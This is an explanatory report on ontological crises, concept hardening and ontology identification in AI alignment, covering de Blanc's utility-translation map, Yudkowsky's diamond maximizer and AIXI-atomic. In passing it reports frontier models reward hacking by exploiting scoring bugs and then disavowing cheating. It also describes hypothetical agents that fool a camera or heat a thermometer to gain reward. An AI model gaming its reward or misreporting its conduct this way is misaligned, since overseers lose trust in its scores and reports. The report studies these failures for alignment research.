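# Ontological crises and concept hardening: when an agent's learned concept of its goal departs from the intended one

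## What a goal about diamonds asks of an agent

An agent undergoes an ontological crisis when it abandons the world model in which its designers defined its goal, so that the goal no longer has a definite meaning. The term goes back to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A related problem can arise without any change of model. An agent that learned its goal from examples may classify all the familiar cases correctly but misjudge unfamiliar ones, and a powerful search for high-scoring outcomes tends to find the cases it misjudges. Both problems belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

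Concept hardening means changing a learned concept so that it stays accurate on outcomes found by searching for high scores. The phrase is not an established technical term. Researchers call this kind of work robust grading, adversarial robustness or conservative concepts, and "hardening" refers to all of it below.

### The agent and its model

The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out the standard picture of an agent. It has a world model $(p, T)$, where $p$ gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world, and $T(z' \mid z, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ turns state $z$ into state $z'$. It has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every trajectory $\tau$, a complete history of states, observations and actions. Its policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed,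 the world model yields a probability for every trajectory; call that distribution $Q_\pi$. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)].$$

The states in a trajectory are part of the agent's model of the world, and the agent never applies $u$ to the world itself. If nothing in the model directly represents diamonds, whoever writes $u$ must first work out which combination of the model's elements amounts to a diamond.

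An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. One agent may use several ontologies. The *Ontology identification problem* entry on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of an aeroplane, which an agent would model as wings for aerodynamics and as atoms for chemistry. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* separates two kinds of change in a model. In an ontic shift, the agent comes to believe that a particular thing exists, such as a diamond in a certain ring. In an ontological shift, it gains or drops a whole class of things, as when it stops modelling matter as atoms. A goal about diamonds survives learning about the ring but may lose its meaning if the agent drops atoms. Levine keeps the world model fixed for simplicity and notes that real agents also revise it.

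Engineers who train a neural network write neither a model nor a utility function into it, so one may doubt that the picture applies. For the model there is a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and that reaches each goal with at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best achievable probability. They offer it either-or choices between incompatible sub-goals and note which it goes for. From these choices alone they can reconstruct the probability $P$ of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

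$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent at 90% of the optimum, the error bound is about 0.24 with goals of 11 steps and 0.075 with goals of 101 steps. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment with unchanging rules, and it doesn't apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. It also doesn't show what ontology the agent uses, or whether anything inside the agent corresponds to "diamond", because the transitions connect states as the mathematicians describe them.

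The utility function can be just as implicit. Levine restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expectation of some $u$, even if they have never written it down. Inferring that $u$ from behaviour is harder. Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal, so watching an agent make diamonds does not establish that diamonds are its goal.

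### Why diamonds

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015) introduced the test case in *Diamond maximizer*. The task is to describe a program that, given practically unlimited computing power, would create as much diamond as it physically could. He chose diamond because physics seems to settle what counts as diamond. A carbon atom belongs to a diamond if it shares electrons, in covalent bonds, with exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured roughly as a clock travelling with each atom would show it.

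Nobody can write down human values with anything like this precision, and many people take that to be the main obstacle to giving a machine good goals. Diamond removes the obstacle. Yudkowsky judged the problem to be extremely hard all the same, and concluded that the complexity of human values cannot be the whole difficulty. He also described an easier version, in which the agent runs on a computer that the rest of the world cannot touch and meets no other agents able to predict it. What mainly remains then is ontology identification, the task of locating the thing the goal is about inside the agent's model of the world. (*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the same phrase for something else, namely getting an agent to have a particular ontology.)

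Yudkowsky allows any crisp wording of his definition, provided that it has no "unforeseen maximum" at things people would not regard as diamonds. The bond count is closer to violating this condition than it looks. Tetrahedral amorphous carbon, a hard industrial coating, consists largely of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours but has no crystal lattice. A jeweller would not call it diamond, but the formula counts those atoms as diamond. If the coating took fewer resources to make than the crystal, a maximiser would make the coating.

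A commenter on Arbital's entry objected that the problem is an artefact of the example. Because diamond looks easy to define, people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, a strategy that the commenter says everyone already accepts is a dead end for real goals. The objection seems right about hand-written utility functions, but the test case also applies to trained agents. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* restates it for an agent that learns from rewards, and relaxes the goal. The agent should end up making a great many diamonds, not necessarily the maximum, and should not pursue "weird proxies" unrelated to diamonds. Nobody has to write a definition in this version, so what matters is which concept the training produces.

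For such an agent, we need to distinguish two concepts of diamond. The intended concept is what the designers mean by "diamond", including how they would, on reflection, classify cases they have not yet encountered. Arbital gives the example of carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier; the designers may never have considered whether a diamond made of it should count. The learned concept is whatever in the agent classifies or scores outcomes as diamond. It need not resemble a definition, and it may be spread over many parts of a network. A false positive is an outcome that the learned concept scores highly but the intended concept excludes.

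How much a false positive matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects outcomes for scoring high. Suppose that one possible product in a million is a worthless material that outscores every real diamond. An agent that compares ten products at random will almost never find it, but one that compares ten million almost certainly will, and will then choose it. Besides the number of options, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other measures of pressure that engineers can limit, including the number of training updates and the drift from a model's earlier behaviour. A cap on drift restricts behaviour directly, at least if the engineers measure the drift accurately, but a cap on edits to a prompt restricts only the text, so somebody still has to test what the edited prompt does. The usual pattern under rising pressure is called Goodhart's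 law, in which "measured reward rises while true performance eventually falls" (*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, 2026).

### Three failures

Suppose that an agent's model consists of atoms, each with a type and a list of neighbours, and that its utility function counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Experiments then lead the agent to a model made of quantum fields, which has no entries for atoms. The utility function now has nothing to count, and the agent's concept of diamond no longer refers to anything in the model. This is an ontological crisis. To resolve it, the agent needs a method of rebinding, which means attaching its old goal to the entities of the new ontology. According to Arbital's entry, a working agent would meet this problem long before it discovered new physics, when it merely found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

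An agent can also misjudge unfamiliar cases even though its concept still has the same referent. Suppose an agent learns from a tray with diamonds on one side and glass and quartz on the other, and its score comes to depend mostly on sparkle. It classifies every stone in the tray correctly. But it scores moissanite, a compound of silicon and carbon that jewellers sell as a diamond substitute, above diamond, because moissanite splits light into colours more strongly. The agent's model of the world has not changed, and may even describe moissanite correctly. The score is wrong because the tray held no other stone that sparkled as much as diamond.

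The agent may instead acquire a different concept that happened to fit the same examples. Suppose a camera inspects whatever the agent makes, and the agent receives a reward each time the picture shows a diamond. "Make diamonds" and "make the camera show diamonds" earn the same reward throughout training. An agent that learned the second goal would, given the chance, hold a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. Levine notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores their actions, often do not adopt that reward as their goal, so the agent could also end up pursuing something else that accompanied the reward.

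The line between misjudging diamonds and pursuing something else is not sharp, since in both cases the examples left something unspecified, but the remedies differ. A few labelled pieces of moissanite would correct the score that relies on sparkle. More labelled stones would do little for the agent that pursues camera images, as long as the labels depend on the same camera, and no number of stones would help an agent that can no longer find atoms in its model. These problems all differ from an ordinary factual error, such as the one in Levine's example of a pizza-delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. The drone has the right goal but a false belief, which a better map would correct.

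Hardening is aimed at misjudged cases, and researchers' names for it reflect different views of where the danger lies. "Robust grading" suggests an agent in which one part proposes plans and another grades them, and the grades have to stay accurate even on plans picked for their high grades. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* rejects this requirement, arguing that an agent's values steer its search and are not what the search works against. "Adversarial robustness" comes from the study of classifiers that people fool with specially made inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies this concern to pairs of systems, where a helper model assists in training or checking a main one, and argues that exploitation becomes likelier when the helper directly supplies the main system's training signal. A conservative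 concept keeps its boundary close to known examples. For diamonds, it would accept only crystals much like those people had already checked, so it would reject some real diamonds.

### Knowing what people mean

A capable agent will probably know what people mean by "diamond". It could predict whether a gemmologist would call a piece of moissanite a diamond, and explain why. But that knowledge is in its world model, and the formula for choosing a policy doesn't require $u$ to use it. Here, "learned concept" means the concept that $u$ uses to score outcomes.

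Existing systems show some evidence of this gap. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes systems that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The same systems showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. A model's answers are weak evidence of what happens inside it while it works, so it helps to examine its internal activity as well. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares a language model before reinforcement learning with two trained versions of it, one that could cheat on programming problems and one that could not. For each of three concepts, the researchers extracted a direction in the model's internal activity. In both trained versions, the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original ones, where 1 means identical, so learning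 to cheat had barely changed these representations. However, three directions are a small sample, and their stability does not show which of them the model relies on when it acts.

People disagree about how much to infer from all this. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* summarises the criticism that Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected common sense to be very hard to get into a machine, yet language models acquired it rather easily. It also gives their reply, which is that they always argued the hard part was getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them. Under *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws a parallel with people who study evolutionary biology, who learn what process made them but do not therefore devote their lives to donating to sperm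 and egg banks.

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that one can know what a concept means without being moved by it, but thinks the evolutionary parallel is misleading. Natural selection could not have pointed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, from the human writing they first train on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He still thinks it quite plausible that present systems have strange motives. For the diamond maximiser, his point would mean that a network that has an accurate concept of diamond before its first reward is more likely to end up scoring outcomes by that concept. But the network will also have an accurate concept of what the camera shows, and rewards that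 come through the camera do not favour one concept over the other.

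## When the agent replaces its model of the world

De Blanc illustrated an ontological crisis with an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the designers can define the goal as a function of atomic motion. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms have no clear definition, so a goal defined by their motion is no longer clearly defined either. The agent now predicts what will happen in the region better than before, but it cannot work out how good any of the predicted outcomes would be.

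The designers could forbid the agent to change its ontology, but de Blanc thought such an agent would not be very powerful. They also cannot always write the goal directly in the better ontology, because they have to understand its states to assign utilities by hand. An agent may learn an ontology from experience that its designers do not understand. De Blanc therefore considered an agent that starts with an ontology its designers understand and later replaces it.

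One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's inputs. The set of possible input sequences stays the same however the agent revises its beliefs about what causes them, so the goal cannot lose its meaning. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a goal of this kind, since it always tries to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc found this design unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an input signal is only a proxy for those effects. An agent with a goal about thermometer readings could heat the thermometer and leave the room cold, just as the agent with the camera could hold up a photograph of a diamond. A goal about the world itself avoids that fault, but somebody then has to provide a way to translate the goal when the agent's model changes.

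### Translating the utility function

Call the old ontology $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The programmers have written a utility function $U$ for the states in $O_0$, and the agent needs one for the states in $O_1$. De Blanc's approach is to construct a map $\phi$ from new states back to old ones. To evaluate a new state, the agent translates it into old terms and looks up the old utility, so its new utility function is the composition $U' = U \circ \phi$. The map is stochastic, which means that it can translate one new state into a mixture of old ones. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state $j$ translates into old state $i$, then

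$$U'(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i).$$

He expected that an agent would in practice spread its belief over many possible ontologies, and he wanted the translation into all of them finished before anyone switched the agent on.

He worked the idea out for finite state models, which have a finite set of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the new state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the transition probabilities, and a single matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The possible actions and observations stay the same when the agent replaces its model.

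His example is a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The table below gives $T_0^R$, the matrix for steps to the right, with the observation matrix $A_0$ under it. Each column stands for the cell the agent is in.

| | In cell 1 | In cell 2 | In cell 3 | In cell 4 |
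|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_0^R$: moves to cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $T_0^R$: moves to cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $T_0^R$: moves to cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $T_0^R$: moves to cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_0$: sees the left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_0$: sees neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $A_0$: sees the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third column of $T_0^R$ has its 1 in the fourth row, because a step right from the third cell leads to the fourth. The second and third columns of $A_0$ are identical, so the two middle cells look the same. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The new matrices follow the same pattern, but now the three middle cells look the same.

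De Blanc set three requirements for $\phi$. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of the states, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should come close to such a matching. He defended the last requirement by arguing that both ontologies model the same reality, so they should resemble that reality and therefore each other. But two models can predict the same observations well with quite different inner workings, which weakens the argument. A later section covers natural latents, a line of research into the conditions under which good models must share some of their structure.

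To measure how well a map meets these requirements, de Blanc introduced a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. Together the two maps should let either model simulate the other, a relation called bisimulation. To predict the result of an action in $O_1$, the agent should be able to translate its state into $O_0$, make the prediction there and translate the result back. In symbols, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and $\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}$ close to $T_0^x$. The two models should also lead the agent to expect similar observations, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$.

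The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\ln(P_k/Q_k)$. It is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and it grows without limit as $Q$ gives less and less probability to something that $P$ makes likely. For matrices, de Blanc summed the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

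This differs from the formula printed in the paper, which has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the two observation terms. Those products are undefined because the matrix dimensions don't match. In the corridor, for example, $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns but $A_0\phi$ has three rows. According to the paper's text, $A_0\phi$ should be near $A_1$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ near $A_0$, so the extra factors are presumably a mistake.

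### What happens in the corridor

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The search stopped at several different local optima. In the best result of ten runs, the map $\phi$ translates the new cells into old ones with these probabilities:

| $\phi$ | From new cell 1 | From new cell 2 | From new cell 3 | From new cell 4 | From new cell 5 |
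|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| To old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| To old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second map, $\phi^{-1}$, translates the old cells into new ones:

| $\phi^{-1}$ | From old cell 1 | From old cell 2 | From old cell 3 | From old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To new cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
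| To new cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| To new cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| To new cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| To new cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map $\phi$ sends the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the second and fourth new cells to the second and third old ones, and the new middle cell to an almost even mixture of the two old middle cells. With this map, $A_0\phi$ equals $A_1$ up to rounding, so the observations match.

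The movements match less well. Suppose the agent steps right from the second of the five cells to the third. To predict this through the old model, it translates its position into the old second cell, moves to the old third cell and translates back with the third column of $\phi^{-1}$. This gives a probability of 0.283 for the correct cell and 0.715 for the fourth cell, two steps from where it started. This prediction adds $-\ln 0.283$, or about 1.26, to the total divergence. The agent can cross four cells in three steps but needs four steps to cross five, so no pair of maps can make every prediction exact.

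De Blanc observed that $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ are both close to the identity matrix, so an agent can translate back and forth and nearly recover its original information. This holds for a round trip that starts in the old model, but not for one that starts in the middle cell of the new model. That trip returns to the middle cell with probability 0.276 and is more likely to end in either of its neighbours. (The paper prints 0.137 in the first row and third column of $\phi\phi^{-1}$, but multiplying the matrices gives 0.001, and 0.137 would make the column sum to more than 1.)

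The agent's original goal was to stand at the right end of the corridor, which is the utility function $U=(0,0,0,1)$. $U\circ\phi$ is the bottom row of $\phi$, $(0,0,0,0,1)$, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. De Blanc considered this the most natural answer, though he allowed that one might, at a stretch, tell the agent to stop one cell short because the corridor was longer than expected.

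Now suppose that the goal were to stand in the old third cell. The new utility function is the third row of $\phi$, $(0,0,0.496,1,0)$, which gives the fourth cell full value and the third cell about half. The agent would give up a certain place in the third cell for any gamble with more than a 49.6% chance of the fourth, even if the other outcomes were worthless. But the old third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no cell in the longer corridor is both. Designers who had cared about the distance from the left end would want the agent in the new third cell, but it would walk past that cell to the fourth. Designers who had cared about the distance from the right end would want the agent in the fourth cell, but they would give the third no value instead of about half.

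### Objections to the map

The goal on the third cell goes wrong because the quantity that de Blanc minimises does not include $U$. The map depends only on how the states behave and what the agent observes in them, so it is the same whatever the designers valued. The map worked for the goal on the right end because an observation distinguishes that cell from the others.

Suppose that an agent can carry a sealed box between two rooms but can never open it. Its model has separate states for a box with a diamond inside and a box with glass inside, and the two kinds of state behave and look exactly alike. Suppose also that the new ontology is identical to the old one. A map that leaves every state alone has a total divergence of zero, but so does a map that swaps diamond and glass throughout, because the swap leaves every matrix unchanged. De Blanc's requirements don't distinguish the two maps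 either, since they rule out any appeal to labels. If the search returned the second map, an agent that had valued boxes of diamond would now value boxes of glass. An action that revealed the contents would remove the ambiguity, so the example covers only differences that the agent cannot detect. Those differences still matter to de Blanc's argument, because he rejected goals about inputs on the ground that designers care about more than what the agent perceives.

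A later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), starts from what people value. It defines a person's ontology as a function $\lambda$ that lists how strongly each feature the person cares about is present in a trajectory $\xi$. The trajectory's value is the sum of those strengths weighted by $R$, $G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle$. An AI system may use other features, provided that some linear map turns them into the person's features and agrees with what the person believes on seeing each observation. Any weighting of the person's features then has an equivalent weighting of the system's features, so the translation loses nothing the person might value. In the corridor, a system could keep all five cells as features and learn their weights from the designers' feedback. Exchanging diamond and glass would not be a valid translation,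 because it would change how much diamond a trajectory contains.

This approach addresses the right problem but needs more information. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people care about, and they propose that large pretrained networks might supply a rich enough set. Their results are theoretical. Feedback fully determines the weights only if the person's beliefs about the observations cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

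A finer model also causes problems. Suppose that an agent models a road as ten numbered stretches and wants to get as far along it as possible, so its utility is the number of the stretch it is in. It then learns to distinguish a hundred positions. If $\phi$ assigns each position to the stretch that contains it, all ten positions in the last stretch have the same utility, and the agent may stop as soon as it enters that stretch, although the designers would have wanted it to keep going. A stochastic map can smooth out the steps by mixing neighbouring stretches, but whether it does so depends on how the agent moves along the road, which gives no information about what the designers wanted.

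De Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. A model with 30 on-off features has about a billion states, so a map between two such models has about $10^{18}$ entries. He also left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. Building the map from the two finished models alone may be needlessly hard. The evidence that leads a scientist to a new theory often shows how the old quantities relate to the new ones, as it did when physicists explained temperature by the motion of particles. An agent that recorded why it changed its model could use that record, along with the two models' matrices, to build the map.

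An agent would never face the crisis in this form if its designers wrote its prior, meaning its initial beliefs about which worlds are possible, in the same fixed ontology as its utility function, because it would never abandon that ontology. If the ontology is rich enough, the agent can describe surprising observations within it. Otherwise, its beliefs fit the observations less and less well. For example, an agent restricted to the four-cell model that stepped right three times from the left end would expect to see the right end, but would see neither end. If its model allowed for occasional slips, it would conclude that one of its steps had failed. Its utility function would remain well defined, though in more complex cases the states it scores might no longer correspond to anything the designers had in mind.

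If an agent has a richer prior and considers corridors of every length from the outset, it needs a utility for the cells in all of them, and its designers must still supply a rule for assigning those utilities. De Blanc also raised this possibility, suggesting a single large model in which the designers give utilities to some states and the agent generalises to the rest. Even an agent that keeps all its models may need to translate between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that models of the same world at different levels of detail do not match perfectly and may contradict each other.

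### How people manage

De Blanc noted that people go through ontological crises too, and suggested finding out how they reinterpret their values. The *ontological crisis* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, gives loss of faith in God as a clear example. The believer's goals came from a particular view of life. Without that view, the goals may seem obsolete or even nonsensical, so the person has to rebuild a set of preferences.

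In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai doubted that losing religious faith is much of an ontological crisis. He compared people to a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function refers to coins. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the utility function no longer receives the list of objects it requires, and the robot's program crashes. Wei Dai argued that people's everyday models likewise divide the world into objects of a few kinds: the self, other people and "dumb matter". A believer's model also contains gods. Losing faith reduces their number to zero but leaves the other categories intact, whereas moving to a model based on particles would remove all of them.

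A commenter on Wei Dai's post thought that he had underestimated the loss. If avoiding God's displeasure matters more to someone than everything else, however small the difference in displeasure, their other values only break ties. When that person stops believing in God, the only values left are ones that almost never affected their choices. The argument is sound for such a person, but there may be very few of them. Believers regularly do things they think God forbids, which suggests that other values were influencing their choices all along.

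People have known about atoms for a long time without losing their values. Wei Dai's explanation was that they keep their everyday ontology and use physics only for particular predictions, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain or to a self. He considered this rather clever but doubted that it would work in a future where minds could exist in countless copies or merge with no clear boundaries. "Other people" would then no longer refer to separate individuals, and patches from physics would not determine how many there were. He also took seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, because evolution put human world models together haphazardly. In that case, people might do little better than the robot.

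Values that rest on a belief in ancestor spirits are a harder case than most losses of faith. Suppose a woman is honest, works hard and looks after her relatives, and says she does so to please the ghosts of her ancestors. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she might give up the values she had justified this way, keep them without the justification, or go on honouring her ancestors in a more abstract sense. She might also keep most of her values and revise those that the belief had distorted. Her past behaviour does not show which she would choose, because someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in with the neighbours or because she likes the smell. She may not trust her own first reaction either, and may want time to think. A machine trying to help her would be wrong to treat that reaction as her considered view.

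### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that when something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value the second thing as they valued the first. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake, and wants the world to be warm as well as to feel warm. Its scientists discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Some members despair because there seems to be no such thing as heat, only moving particles. Yudkowsky replies that the water is as warm as it ever was. The species now knows what warmth consists of and can attach its old feelings to the new description, which is what this report calls rebinding.

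Yudkowsky does not claim that reason compels anyone to do this. People whose feelings about warmth are still unsettled can come to value kinetic energy, or they can stop caring about warmth at all. Both outcomes are stable, because a person who has reached either one does not want to switch to the other, so wanting to be consistent gives no reason to choose between them. He appeals instead to the feelings people have before they adopt any theory, and expects most people to find it more sensible to keep the value than to lose it.

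Heat is a convenient example because the old idea and the new one correspond closely. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes discussions of the subject for usually choosing cases where the right resolution seems moderately obvious. Yudkowsky does consider some less obvious cases. In one, the imagined species values both the heat of fireplaces and the "heat" of chilli peppers, and must decide whether to keep valuing two unrelated physical things or change its mind about one of them.

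An agent may explain a value with a theory that rests on a false belief. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that caloric made warmth good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, its members could look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks they would do better to drop the theory and start again from their original feeling about warmth. He treats the loss of belief in God the same way. Someone who held that goodness is whatever God wants could despair, look for the nearest substitute for God, or return to the moral feelings that came before the theory. Yudkowsky expects most people to find the last option the most appealing. For the woman with the ancestors, that would mean asking what she felt about honesty before anyone told her about ghosts.

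Returning to earlier feelings may have its own drawback. Yudkowsky raises two competing arguments, both only for discussion. The first is that Christian beliefs about souls seem to have helped start the movement against slavery, so people who discarded every moral conviction with a factual mistake in its history might lose some of the best ones. The second is that most explicit moral theories held today are incoherent, evil or both, and that trying to preserve them all would produce nothing coherent. He doesn't settle which moral beliefs to keep.

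De Blanc's map does the equivalent of looking for the nearest thing to caloric. Every column of $\phi$ sums to 1, so each new state has to count as a mixture of old ones, and the method cannot represent the possibility that an old concept rested on a mistake. This does little harm when the old concept was roughly right, as with "carbon" once an agent learns about atomic nuclei. When it was not, the agent would have to go back to what the concept was based on. For an agent with a hand-written utility function, that is the concept its designers intended, which exists only in their minds, so the agent would need a way to consult them or predict their verdicts. It would also need a reason to do so. An agent that has stopped valuing anything about temperature has no such reason, and it is as consistent as one that has rescued the goal.

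## Finding the diamonds inside a model nobody designed

The designers in de Blanc's example wrote their agent's first model themselves, so they knew which cell of the corridor each state stood for. When a machine learns its model from data, its designers don't start out knowing what the parts of the model stand for. They have to find the diamonds in it before they can attach a goal to them, a task called ontology identification. Yudkowsky distinguishes two obstacles to this task in Arbital's entry on the subject, which Pärnpuu attributes to him in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016).

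When the substrate is unknown, the designers don't know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define carbon by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may consist of something physicists have yet to find. When the representation is unknown, the designers may know exactly what a diamond is but not which numbers in the machine's memory stand for one. They might show the machine a diamond and a lump of graphite through its camera and note which parts of the memory respond differently, but they would have to start again if the machine reorganised its memory to save time.

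### Programs that only predict sense data

The problem of representation is easiest to see in AIXI-tl, a finite version of Hutter's ideal agent AIXI. AIXI-tl treats every program that is shorter than $l$ bits and runs in less than time $t$ as a hypothesis about its surroundings. Given the agent's actions, each program predicts the agent's sense data and rewards. AIXI-tl gives more weight to short programs and to those that have predicted well, and takes the action for which the weighted programs predict the most reward.

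To make this agent maximise diamond, its designers would need a rule that takes any such program and returns an amount of diamond. They know how to interpret the program's outputs, which have the same format as the camera data, but not what it stores while computing them. One accurate program might keep a list of atoms, and another might use a compressed code that no chemist would recognise. Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a program that simulates a whole universe, in which a civilisation evolves and has some incentive to predict the agent's camera data. To find the diamonds in that program, a rule would have to locate the civilisation and decode its members' thoughts, and it would succeed only if they had already worked out how much diamond there was around the agent.

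A rule that ignored the program's inner workings would not work either. In the earlier example of a sealed box that an agent can carry but never open, one program could model the box with a diamond inside and another could model it with glass inside. Both programs make the same predictions for every sequence of actions, so a rule that used only the predictions would give them the same score. Such a rule always yields a goal about sense data, the kind of goal de Blanc rejected.

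### An agent whose models contain only atoms

Designers could avoid the decoding problem by allowing only hypotheses they know how to read. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who build an agent called AIXI-atomic. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms in one fixed format. As in the earlier example of an ontological crisis, each atom has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of neighbours, and the utility function counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Since all the hypotheses share this format, the function works on any future the agent considers.

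Classical physics wrongly predicts that hot objects give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so Yudkowsky grants that the programmers have patched the simulation rules to reproduce everything they have observed so far. He also grants that every simulated universe contains one computer of unlimited power, which runs the agent, and that the agent knows how to convert the simulated light reaching its webcam into camera data. The agent starts with a probability for each universe and updates it as data arrive. For each possible action, it calculates how much diamond would exist in each universe, averages the amounts weighted by probability, and takes the action with the highest average.

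Experiments then reveal nuclear and quantum phenomena. None of the agent's hypotheses contains a nucleus, but a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that fits the new data is therefore that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world and sending the results to the agent's webcam. Unlike the agent that could only model a corridor of four cells and had no good explanation for a fifth, AIXI-atomic has a hypothesis that predicts its data well, but that hypothesis misdirects its goal.

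If the hypothesis were true, everything people call a diamond would be a pattern in the giant computer's memory, and the utility function would count only carbon in the universe outside the simulation. The agent therefore chooses its actions to maximise the diamond out there. Yudkowsky thinks it is not obvious what the agent would do, but it would no longer have any reason to turn the matter around it into diamond, which is what it was built to do.

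Adding quantum hypotheses to the agent's collection would not help unless the programmers also changed the utility function. Suppose that the function returns some constant $c$ for any universe in which it finds no atoms to count. Let $A$ be the set of classical hypotheses, $P(h)$ the agent's current probability for hypothesis $h$, and $D(h,a)$ the amount of diamond that would result from action $a$ if $h$ were true. The expected utility of the action is then

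$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_{h \in A} P(h)\,D(h,a) + c\Bigl(1-\sum_{h \in A} P(h)\Bigr).$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses as it would if it gave the quantum hypotheses zero probability. Suppose it is 99.9999% certain that the world is quantum-mechanical, and one action would turn a planet into diamond in a quantum world but do nothing in a classical one. The agent would instead choose an action whose only effect is an extra gram of diamond if the world is classical. Yudkowsky describes such an agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

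Programmers today would write the format in terms of quantum fields instead of atoms. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental. Yudkowsky recommends a design that doesn't depend on knowing the final physics or, failing that, a prominent warning that it does.

### Rebinding when the level of detail changes

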